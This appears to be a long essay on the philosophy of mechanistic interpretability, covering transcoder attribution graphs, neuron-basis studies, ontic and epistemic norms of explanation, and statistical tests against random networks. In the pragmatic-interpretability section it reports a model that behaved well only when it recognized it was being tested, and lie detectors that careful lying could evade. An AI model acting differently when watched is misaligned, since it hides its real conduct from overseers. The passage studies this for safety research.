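A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point but not how the network gets from one point to the next. A transcoder does more, because it learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, again through a small number of active features, and so can take the MLP's place. Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer version. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones:

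$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\ell' \to \ell}\; a_{\ell'}$$

Here $\hat{y}_\ell$ is the predicted output of the MLP at layer $\ell$, $a_{\ell'}$ holds the strengths of the features that take their input at layer $\ell'$, and the matrix $W_{\ell' \to \ell}$ determines what they contribute at layer $\ell$.

They did this for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder for the small model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

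The researchers built a replacement model by keeping the attention layers and substituting the transcoder for every MLP. With the largest transcoder, the 18-layer model and its replacement chose the same next token on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The test left out tokens that the original model got wrong and tokens that it predicted with at least 80% confidence, which the researchers considered boring, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Still, a substitute that disagrees this often is not much use for explaining a particular answer. Small errors in early layers change the inputs to later layers, where the transcoder then makes larger errors.

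For this reason, they built a separate local replacement model for each prompt. They ran the original model on the prompt and recorded where each attention head attended, the constants used for rescaling, and the transcoder's error at every layer and position. They then held these fixed and added the errors back.

| | In place of the MLPs | Attention | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
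| Replacement model | features | computed afresh | same top token on 50% of the selected prompts (18-layer model) |
| Local replacement model | features plus recorded errors | fixed as in the original's run | exact, on one prompt |

The exact agreement in the last row is not evidence that the features are right. If an MLP adds 10 to a number in the residual stream and the features add only 7, the local model adds the missing 3. If the features had added −50, the local model would have added 60 and matched the original just as well. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that an exact match does not guarantee the same mechanism. They compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, such as a straight line that touches a curve at one point and soon diverges from it.

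### Drawing the graph

With attention and rescaling fixed, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product. If feature $s$ has strength $a_s$ and connects to feature $t$ with weight $w_{s \to t}$, it contributes

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

to the input of $t$, and all such contributions add up to $t$'s total input. The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs, and its arrows carry the contributions.

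The full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so the researchers delete the parts that have little influence on the output. For one prompt, light pruning left 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87. This score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph rather than from errors or deleted nodes. The default setting left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and the strictest left 27 nodes and a score of 0.58.

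They then group features by hand. In a graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one group contains features for Jordan and other celebrities, along with a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan". They included that feature because it shared a facet relevant to the prompt. This is a reasonable way to draw a diagram, but a reader who sees a box labeled with a celebrity's name would not guess that it contains this mix of features.

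One of their clearest graphs is for the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features for saying the first letter of each word in the right position, and these lead to a feature for saying "DAG". The published diagram is a simplified version of the pruned graph, which is a reduced version of the full graph of the local replacement model. To explain the 18-layer model as well, the diagram needs support from experiments on that model.

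### Checking the graph against the original

Ameisen and colleagues ran such experiments by changing the strength of a group of features and adding the changed contribution to the original model's computation. They usually reversed the sign. When they did this to the features for one word in the acronym prompt, the features for that word's initial weakened. Reversing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened the features for saying "DA".

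The results for an addition problem, 36 + 59, were more surprising. The graph of Haiku shows one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was still correct, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2. The model answered 91, and the researchers warn against reading much into these numbers. But suppressing the last-digit features left the size features mostly intact, and vice versa, which is good evidence that Haiku itself has separate paths.

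They also measured how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions in general. When they ablated one feature, the size of the effect on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph. They then made the same changes in the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the normalized squared error was already about 0.4, and the differences grew considerably over later layers. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations better but were worse at predicting the size of the effects.

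This last result shows that explanatory faithfulness, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi first define it, is not enough. One substitute can match the original's activations more closely than another at every layer and still respond less like the original to interventions. Ameisen and colleagues call the match between responses "mechanistic faithfulness", and say that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned a different function.

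The experiments on particular prompts are also fairly lenient. The researchers changed whole groups of features at once, mostly checked whether an effect went in the right direction, and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect after trying several. More importantly, they kept the attention patterns fixed during the interventions, as they had in the graph. If reversing the "Digital" features would have made the model attend to different words, that change could not have appeared in either the graph or the experiment.

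What Ameisen and colleagues explain therefore changes from step to step. The full attribution graph describes the local replacement model very accurately because they built that model to make such a graph possible. Before the interventions, they treat the graph as only a hypothesis about the original model, which is all it is at that stage. The interventions give them evidence for particular claims about the original, such as that Haiku computes the last digit of a sum separately from its size, but the rest of the graph still describes the substitute.

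An ontic theorist would want to say that the explanation of "95" is in Haiku, but this is harder to say than it was for GPT-2 small. The 26 heads of GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit existed before anyone studied them, whereas the 30 million features belong to the transcoder, and Haiku has no separate part for any of them. An ontic theorist can claim at most that some features correspond to patterns in Haiku's activations that affect what it does. On the epistemic view, using a substitute is not a problem, because scientists always explain with representations. But Wright and van Eck's standards still require the representation to be true of Haiku, so both sides need the same experiments.

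### The return to neurons

A simpler solution would be to study the network's own neurons, without a substitute. Ameisen and colleagues thought that graphs of raw neurons would give useful insights, although their transcoders did much better than neurons on every measure they used. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that MLP neurons give as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do, and they traced circuits directly on the neurons.

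In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata went further and argued that researchers had abandoned neurons by mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the original example of superposition in InceptionV1, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. He now thinks he and Olah misread this example, because no later part of the network reads the combination back out.

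He also suggests that neurons may seem to have unrelated jobs because they developed in small steps. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the final neuron might think that it mixed two unrelated things. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. They estimate that about 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

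Cammarata says the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single thing. He says he included a number mainly because early readers wanted one.

A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer measurements from a larger Qwen model, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The researchers also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, and had another model use each description to predict the neuron's activations token by token. Replacing the real activations with these predictions undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. In this test, the description substitutes for one neuron, and the remaining 27% roughly measures what the description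 leaves out.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the residual stream. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

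One of their examples is a neuron in a Llama model that promotes the word "John" in two unrelated settings, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. An automated description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention John. The neuron looks like a mix of unrelated topics if we describe it by its inputs, but it has a single function if we describe it by its output. The neuron is the same under both descriptions, so whether it counts as readable depends partly on which one we use.

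Neurons are also useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do. They also report that neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. It measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. No one can read an account with 286,000 parts, even if each part has a clear label. For the model that Tigges and colleagues tested, the share of active neurons kept was about 18%,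 not 7.8%, once inneratom-ai also counted an expert that is always on.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image model, neurons did worse than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The paper concludes that neurons do not capture AlexNet's distributed representations. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, proposes a compromise in which something like superposition occurs in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. If so, researchers could read the neurons directly but would still need other tools for the stream that connects them.

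Under the ontic norm, neurons have one clear advantage. Switching off a neuron changes a part that the network really has, so researchers don't have to ask whether a second network resembles the first. They still have to ask whether a unit's label describes it accurately, and this problem is the same for neurons as for features. Neurons also need not be the right unit for every question, just as atoms are real but are not the right unit for explaining a traffic jam. The neuron results are strong enough that researchers who want a trained substitute should now have to say what it adds. For models that use hundreds of thousands of neurons per token, it may well add a shorter account.

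### Harmless simplifications and wrong mechanisms

A replacement model is false in several respects, as are most scientific models. Physiologists, for example, describe an axon, the long fibre of a nerve cell, as a perfect cylinder with the same concentration of ions everywhere, though no real axon is like that. Craver accepts such assumptions because he thinks they can reveal aspects of the real structure that would otherwise be hard to see. The model then conveys true information about the explanation without being a true representation of it.

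Craver concludes that idealization is a problem for theories of reference, not for theories of explanation, because the only question is how a partly false model can represent the world. This keeps his theory simple, but researchers still have the hard task of working out which parts of a model are false. A physiologist knows that the cylinder is the false part of the model and the ion currents are not, whereas someone with a graph of 55 features does not know in advance which of them correspond to anything in Haiku.

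Some philosophers defend approximate explanations of AI in particular. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) calls for "bounded factivity", meaning truth within limits that researchers state openly and test. Oh is mainly concerned with AI that helps scientists study something else. For example, an approximate account of a diagnostic model might suggest that some biological mechanism causes a disease, and doctors could then test this against medical evidence. The account would be useful even if it were inaccurate about the model. Interpretability researchers can't use this defence, because the network is what they want to explain. They can still accept Oh's condition that an approximation should come with stated limits, which is similar to Bokulich's requirement that scientists credential their fictions.

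One way to find a simplified model's limits is to correct a false assumption and see whether the answer changes. The assumption is a harmless simplification if the answer stays the same; otherwise, the model has the wrong mechanism for that question, however well it matches the outputs. A physiologist modeling an axon can put in its real shape and see whether the predicted pulse changes much. A replacement model's answers are claims about what depends on what, so researchers have to check them by intervening on the original network, which doesn't contain the simplification.

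Fixed attention is a good test case. The fixed patterns may not matter much for explaining how the model gets from words to their initials in the acronym example. Researchers could check by repeating the interventions while letting attention respond. In other cases, fixing attention clearly matters. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". That is true but nearly useless. In simpler models, a head attends to "Sally" because it came after an earlier "Aunt". If Haiku does something similar, the graph leaves this interesting step unexplained. In Craver's terms, the graph is a sketch with a gap, but it would not mislead anyone who knew that attention was fixed.

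The recorded errors can leave a similar gap. Ameisen and colleagues disguised a request for malware with scrambled capital letters, and Haiku refused it. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were errors, so the graph could not show where the refusal came from. A graph also leaves out inactive features, even if their inactivity is the reason for the answer. Haiku has "can't answer" features, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why Haiku makes something up, researchers have to know why the "can't answer" features were off. The researchers found this circuit by comparing prompts about known and unknown people.

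A simplification can also put something false in the graph. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other through the layers. The cross-layer version moves all the Copenhagen features down to layer 1, which makes the graph much easier to read. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if the reinforcement also happens in the original model, the cross-layer graph has the wrong causal structure. Someone who only wants to know whether the answer depends on "Copenhagen" can ignore this. But an engineer who wants to stop the model from saying "Denmark" might conclude from the cross-layer graph that suppressing Copenhagen in layer 1 is enough, when the later layers could bring it back.

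## How the two views judge an interpretability result

The cross-layer graph for "Copenhagen" is an improvement by the epistemic norm because it is much easier to read than the layer-by-layer version. But it may have the wrong causal structure, which would make it worse by the ontic norm. The two norms can also lead to different judgments of the other common kinds of interpretability result.

| Result | Meets the ontic norm if | Fails the ontic norm if | Meets the epistemic norm if | Fails the epistemic norm if |
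|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | the network uses the information that the probe reads | nothing later in the network depends on that information | people know what it detects and can rely on it for new inputs | nobody can say what it detects or when it will go wrong |
| Circuit | its parts produce the behaviour in the intact network | it works alone, but other parts produce the behaviour in the intact network | readers can use it to predict what a change will do | it has too many parts to follow |
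| Labelled feature | the network represents and uses what the label names | the feature exists only in the dictionary, or the label is wrong | someone who has only the label can predict when the feature is active | the label is so vague that it fits almost any text |
| Replacement-model graph | its arrows match causal influences in the original network | its arrows hold only in the replacement | readers can trace the answer back to the prompt and know where the graph has gaps | it has hundreds of nodes, or hides its gaps |

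Either side of the philosophical debate can use both norms. Wright and van Eck require explanations to be true, so for them a graph whose arrows hold only in the replacement is a failed explanation. Craver would use only the ontic norm to judge how much each of the four results explains.

A result can also meet one norm but not the other. Suppose a probe reliably detects angry customers from activations that have no effect on a model's replies. A company could use the probe to decide when to bring in a human, even though the probe doesn't explain why the model replies as it does. Conversely, a circuit with ten thousand components could correctly describe how the model produces its replies but be too large for a person to understand or use.

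### Explanatory virtues

Even the full printout of a network's calculation meets Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conditions for a valid explanation. In *Evaluating Explanations*, they judge which valid explanations are better by looking for explanatory virtues, which they define as properties that make an explanation more likely to be true.

Their list of explanatory virtues draws on four traditions in the philosophy of science. Bayesians contribute accuracy, which is the probability an explanation gives to the data researchers already have, and precision, which is higher when an explanation rules out more. Thomas Kuhn adds consistency, simplicity and fruitfulness, which means success on data nobody had when the explanation was proposed. Karl Popper and David Deutsch want explanations to be falsifiable and hard to vary. The last virtue, appealing to general principles, comes from Hempel's interest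 in laws.

Some of the virtues have exact definitions. Co-explanation measures how much better an explanation $E$ does on several observations together than on each one alone:

$$\mathrm{CoEx}(E) = \log \frac{P(x_1, \ldots, x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}$$

Suppose researchers are about to ablate the same head during two tasks. On one account, the head does the same job in both, so the ablation will harm either both tasks or neither, with equal probability. The probability of harm to each task is then 1/2, and so is the probability of harm to both. On a second account, the two harms are independent, each with probability 1/2, so the probability of both is 1/4. If the ablation harms both tasks, the first account has a co-explanation of $\log_2(\tfrac{1}{2} / \tfrac{1}{4})$, or 1 bit, and the second has none.

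An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

$$\mathrm{hv}(E) = \log \mathrm{Acc}(E) - k(E)$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}$ is its accuracy and $k$ its complexity. The name-completion circuit with a useless 27th head fails this test, because deleting the head makes the circuit simpler without making it less accurate.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between explanations. The printout does badly on all three. It is accurate, precise and falsifiable, but it compresses nothing, makes no new predictions and treats every input separately. So the printout meets the definition of a valid explanation, but these virtues rule it out.

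Accuracy and fruitfulness are mainly ontic norms if the data include activations or the effects of interventions, not just outputs. Simplicity, co-explanation and the appeal to general principles look more like epistemic norms, since they make an account easier to remember and reuse. Being hard to vary combines both kinds of norm, because its formula subtracts complexity from accuracy.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi would disagree with this division, because they think every virtue on the list is a sign that an explanation is true. Their view is plausible for explanations that researchers keep patching with special exceptions, since enough exceptions can fit any data. It is less plausible as a general claim about what is inside networks. Anyone who looked only at faithfulness and simplicity would have preferred Wang and colleagues' smaller circuit, which turned out to be incomplete.

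### How current methods rate

Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate four methods by which of the virtues each one rewards, so a particular explanation may be better or worse than its method's rating.

Clustering sorts inputs or activations into groups and treats a typical member of each group as a guide to the rest. The result is simple and testable, but it doesn't describe a causal process. Sparse autoencoders do well on accuracy and favor one kind of simplicity by keeping few features active. Their explanations may still be easy to vary because some features have little effect on the model's output and researchers often enlarge the dictionary without a clear reason.

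Circuits are strong on falsifiability and accuracy under interventions but weak on unification, because researchers mostly study one circuit at a time and have no general laws about which circuits to expect. Ayonrinde and Jaburi worry that cataloguing a model's features could become like naming every species of beetle without learning how beetles evolved.

They rate compact proofs, the method behind the third account of the permutation networks, as the most promising because this method rewards both accuracy and simplicity. But nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

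For autoencoders, they recommend counting the bits needed to describe the active features rather than the number of features. They say this avoids unwanted feature splitting and makes the explanation unique, but it can't do so in every case. In the example of the red and blue squares and circles, suppose all four drawings are equally common. Naming the colour and the shape takes one bit each, and picking one drawing out of four takes two bits. Both dictionaries therefore need the same number of bits, even if the next layer uses only colour.

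*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* reduces the quality of an explanation to two measures, faithfulness and complexity, and treats interpretability as a constrained optimization problem. Two measures are easier to apply than a dozen explanatory virtues, but researchers still have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a shorter explanation and which data to measure accuracy on.

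### Fixing the task before judging the explanation

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes those decisions explicit. It defines an interpretability task by the choice of questions, their relative importance, the allowed explanations and the error measure. For name completion, the questions might be what GPT-2 small would output after various ablations, the allowed explanations might be circuits, and the error might be the difference between the predicted and actual probabilities of each name. For a probe, the questions concern the unaltered network, the allowed explanations are usually linear maps, and the error is the share of wrong classifications.

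Researchers choose the task to suit their purpose. If they want to control a model, they should include questions about interventions, which they may not need if they only want to predict its behaviour. Once they have chosen the task, finding the best explanation becomes what the paper calls an "objective inference problem".

Suppose circuit A gives wrong answers to 2% of questions about ordinary sentences and 40% of questions about sentences in which both names occur twice, while circuit B gives wrong answers to 6% and 10%. If one question in 20 is about a sentence of the second kind, A is better, with a total error of 3.9% against 6.2%. If half of them are, B is better, with 8% against 21%. How we weight the two kinds of sentence depends on what we want to know, but once we have chosen the weights, our preferences no longer affect which circuit is better.

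The best explanation the task allows may still be bad. If every linear probe makes large errors, for example, researchers have learned that they need a different kind of explanation. Researchers could also rig the task by allowing only a few weak rivals to the explanation they like. The framework can't prevent this, but if researchers report the task, readers can at least see that the short list of rivals was an assumption and not a finding.

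### Testing a result against random networks

The same paper recommends a statistical test of whether a result depends on what the network has learned. Researchers compute a score for the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy. They then make $B$ copies with random weights, repeat the whole analysis on each, and calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{random copies that score at least as high as the trained network}\}}{B + 1}$$

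If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be like one more random copy. With 20 copies, it would have a 1 in 21 chance of coming first, so the smallest possible p-value is about 4.8%, just below the usual threshold of 5%. With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 1%.

Twenty copies are enough for one test, but researchers often run a test at every layer. BERT has 12 layers, and the simplest correction for 12 tests divides the threshold by 12, which gives 1/240. Researchers would then need 239 random copies for any single layer to pass.

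To show why the comparison matters, the researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT with entirely random weights and looked for signs of whether each review was positive. Some activations correlated with sentiment at the 5% level, and a simple probe did better than chance. Correcting for the number of comparisons should remove the correlations, but a probe's success can be real and still mislead, because random layers preserve much of the information in the words.

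That is how probes for sentiment could beat chance on the trained BERT without significantly beating those on random copies. The researchers repeated the test with parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. This time, probes on the trained network's middle layers did beat those on the random copies, but probes on its other layers did not. The other layers may still contain the information, but this test can't distinguish what they contain from what random layers would have passed along.

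In a third experiment, they used Pythia-160M, a small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time, they kept the trained token embeddings and randomized only the later layers. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the last trained layers did clearly better than the random ones. This test shows that the later layers add geographical information. It can't show how much geography the model had already learned in its embeddings, because the trained and randomized models share them.

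With a threshold of 5%, up to one random network in 20 will still pass the test, so the paper's claim that no such artifacts can remain after full randomization is too strong. Passing also shows that training affected the score, but not that the model uses what the probe detects.

### Whether realists and pragmatists can agree on this

*Dead Salmons* presents its framework as acceptable to both realists about a network's algorithm and pragmatists, who judge explanations by their use. Pragmatists can choose the task that suits them, and realists can use the framework to ask about identifiability. The paper also argues that pragmatists need statistical tests, because an artifact can score well on a benchmark of usefulness.

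Both sides could adopt the procedure, but they would interpret its results differently. If the task allows only linear probes, one of them is objectively best, but it may reveal nothing about how the network works. A pragmatist can still call it the best explanation for that purpose, whereas a realist would say that the task never tested explanations. The paper sides with the pragmatist. It denies that a network has a single correct explanation and describes explanations as summaries that are useful for particular purposes. A realist can therefore accept the framework as an account of evidence but not of what explanations are.

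Some defenders of the epistemic view would object too. The framework does not apply to studies of what people understand. It can account for readability by restricting the allowed explanations, for example to circuits with at most 20 parts, but the error measure only compares answers with the network's behaviour. An explanation could therefore win the task even if nobody understood it. That would be a serious gap for Bokulich, who thinks explanation aims at human understanding, but Wright and van Eck could probably accept it.

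### The case for judging by use

Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that researchers should aim at understanding instead of explanation. Philosophers traditionally require explanations to be true, and Páez thinks that explanations of a deep network can't meet this requirement because nobody can trace its decisions to particular causal paths. Understanding requires less. For example, a subway map distorts distances and moves tunnels, but it helps passengers if it has the right lines, stations and connections. Páez borrows Catherine Elgin's phrase "true enough" for such models, and whether a model is true enough depends on what people want to do with it.

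His claim about tracing now looks too strong, since Wang and colleagues traced much of the name-completion behaviour to particular heads. But researchers still have to approximate large models, so his question about when an approximation is good enough remains. He thinks a simplified model of a network should match the network closely, come with enough information about its limits, and be understandable to its intended users.

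The last condition depends on who the users are. A doctor or parole officer who relies on a network will not become a computer scientist, and Páez complains that AI researchers often build explanations for themselves. He found few experiments on what other people can follow. In one, Huysmans and colleagues gave 51 business students credit-scoring problems. The students were more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables than with decision trees or lists of rules. The study was small and used very simple models, but unlike any faithfulness score, it measured the epistemic norm directly.

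Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reaches a similar position after disappointing research results. The company's mechanistic interpretability team had hoped to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now starts from a goal that matters for the safety of future AI and looks for a proxy task that can measure progress towards that goal on today's models. The team tries the simplest methods first, even if they don't involve looking inside the model.

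Its main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because it had become good at recognizing tests and behaved well when it did. Researchers used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations associated with this recognition. When they subtracted the direction, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. They understood very little about how the model recognized tests, and sparse autoencoders, despite years of work on them, did no better than this simple method.

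The DeepMind team also regrets spending much of 2024 reducing autoencoders' reconstruction error, which taught it little about whether they were useful. It learned more by testing a prediction that classifiers built on a few autoencoder features would hold up better on unfamiliar data. The prediction was mostly false. This is a good argument against relying on readable features and low error alone. Proxy tasks can also test understanding itself. In one study, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to find it.

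### When a useful result stops working

Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task is weak evidence about other situations unless the task rules out internal explanations that would succeed there but fail elsewhere. They give several examples of useful results that failed under new conditions. Edits to a model's answer about a fact can disappear when someone paraphrases the question, steering directions can have the wrong strength on unfamiliar inputs, and probes can fail when the data change.

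The DeepMind team knows about this danger. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and still miss a model that lies more carefully. The team therefore recommends testing on different data and replacing a proxy once it stops tracking the real goal. These steps help with changes researchers can already imagine and test, but the team is mainly interested in future models, which nobody can test yet.

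Páez raises the same problem, so he doesn't support judging explanations by use alone. Someone who knows only which inputs go with which outputs trusts the network as they would an oracle. He thinks people need at least some understanding of a network's inner workings to know whether it has learned a pattern that will persist.

Studying a model's internals does not guarantee that a result will hold up, however, because researchers find circuits on particular prompts too, and those circuits can do badly on others. A good mechanistic account can still show where to expect failures. Wang and colleagues' account suggested that repeating both names would cause GPT-2 small to make mistakes, and it did. The model's success on ordinary sentences would not have suggested this.

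The audit of Sonnet 4.5 also relied on a causal claim. The 8% is evidence of how the model behaves outside tests only if subtracting the direction suppressed its recognition of tests, rather than just making it behave worse. The DeepMind team calls this kind of check a core difficulty. In the audit, several directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test without making it misbehave. So pragmatists also need the ontic norm, but only for the claim their use depends on, and they can reasonably reply that this is far short of a complete mechanism. Leo Gao still defends the larger aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, partly because a mechanistic understanding makes it much easier to work out what is going on.

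### From information to mechanism

Hu and colleagues compare interpretability with neuroscience and divide the path from an observation to a mechanism into steps. A study doesn't have to follow a fixed order or include every step, but evidence for one step is not evidence for the next.

A probe can show that information is present even if the rest of the system doesn't use it. When people look at pictures, researchers can read an object's category from activity in many parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people classify the object. To show that a network uses information, researchers can remove or change it and see whether later steps respond as expected.

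Even then, researchers may not know what the component does. If they briefly silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song suffers immediately, but after permanent damage to the same region, the song recovers. The sudden silencing also disturbs other regions, so researchers can't attribute its effect to the silenced region alone. For a network, researchers should first state what job they think a component does, then choose interventions for which rival accounts predict different results.

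Researchers also have to find out how the parts depend on each other. When a mouse has to wait before making a movement, a region on each side of its brain shows activity that predicts the movement. In one experiment, researchers briefly silenced one side, and its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait was over. Either side can therefore maintain the activity and restore it in the other, which researchers could not have learned by silencing only one.

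The last step is to check what stays the same across conditions. Hu and colleagues cite work in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly stable during training and across model sizes, even though the components carrying it out changed. The algorithm is then a better candidate for a general explanation than a list of heads. At every step, the result also depends on how researchers measure it, as the varying faithfulness scores for the name-completion circuit show.

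Researchers can use these steps to identify what kind of evidence is missing, but not to decide how much evidence is enough. The steps also concern only the ontic norm, so a mechanism could pass every one and still be too complicated for anyone to follow.

### One claim at three strengths

Researchers often word their results as if they had taken more of these steps than they have. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. The annotators had to infer the strength of a claim from verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely, so the study is better evidence that readers might misread the claims than that the claims are false.

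"We found the circuit for name completion" is a typical case, because it could mean any of the following:

| Strength | More exact wording | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | "With this ablation, this circuit reproduces most of the model's preference for the right name on these prompts." | a score, a full description of the ablation, and the scores of random circuits for comparison |
| Medium | "In the intact model, these heads help to choose the name, and each group does the job we describe." | measurements of what the heads contribute in ordinary runs, and interventions, some of them on new prompts, for which rival accounts of each job predict different results |
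| Strong | "This is the mechanism by which the model chooses names." | all of the above, tests of how the parts depend on each other, a search for other circuits that fit equally well, and stable results across all the sentences the claim covers |

For GPT-2 small, the evidence clearly supports the weak claim. It also supports much of the medium claim, because Wang and colleagues measured what the Name Movers send directly to the output, separated the position signal from the name signal, and correctly predicted the effect of repeating both names. It doesn't support the strong claim, because the circuit failed the hardest completeness test and the study did not analyse the MLPs.

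Claims about a single sentence need similar care. Researchers can rerun the sentence about Mary and John without the Name Movers, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. But they still have to decide what else to hold fixed. The model's preference for "Mary" hardly changes if the backup heads are free to respond, but it would probably fall much further if researchers held those heads at their original activations. Whether the model would have written "Mary" without the Name Movers may therefore have two correct answers, depending on whether the backup heads can respond.

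The three wordings leave open whether people can understand the circuit. Researchers who also want to claim that they can could show the diagram to readers who haven't seen the results and ask them to predict what the model will do when both names occur twice.
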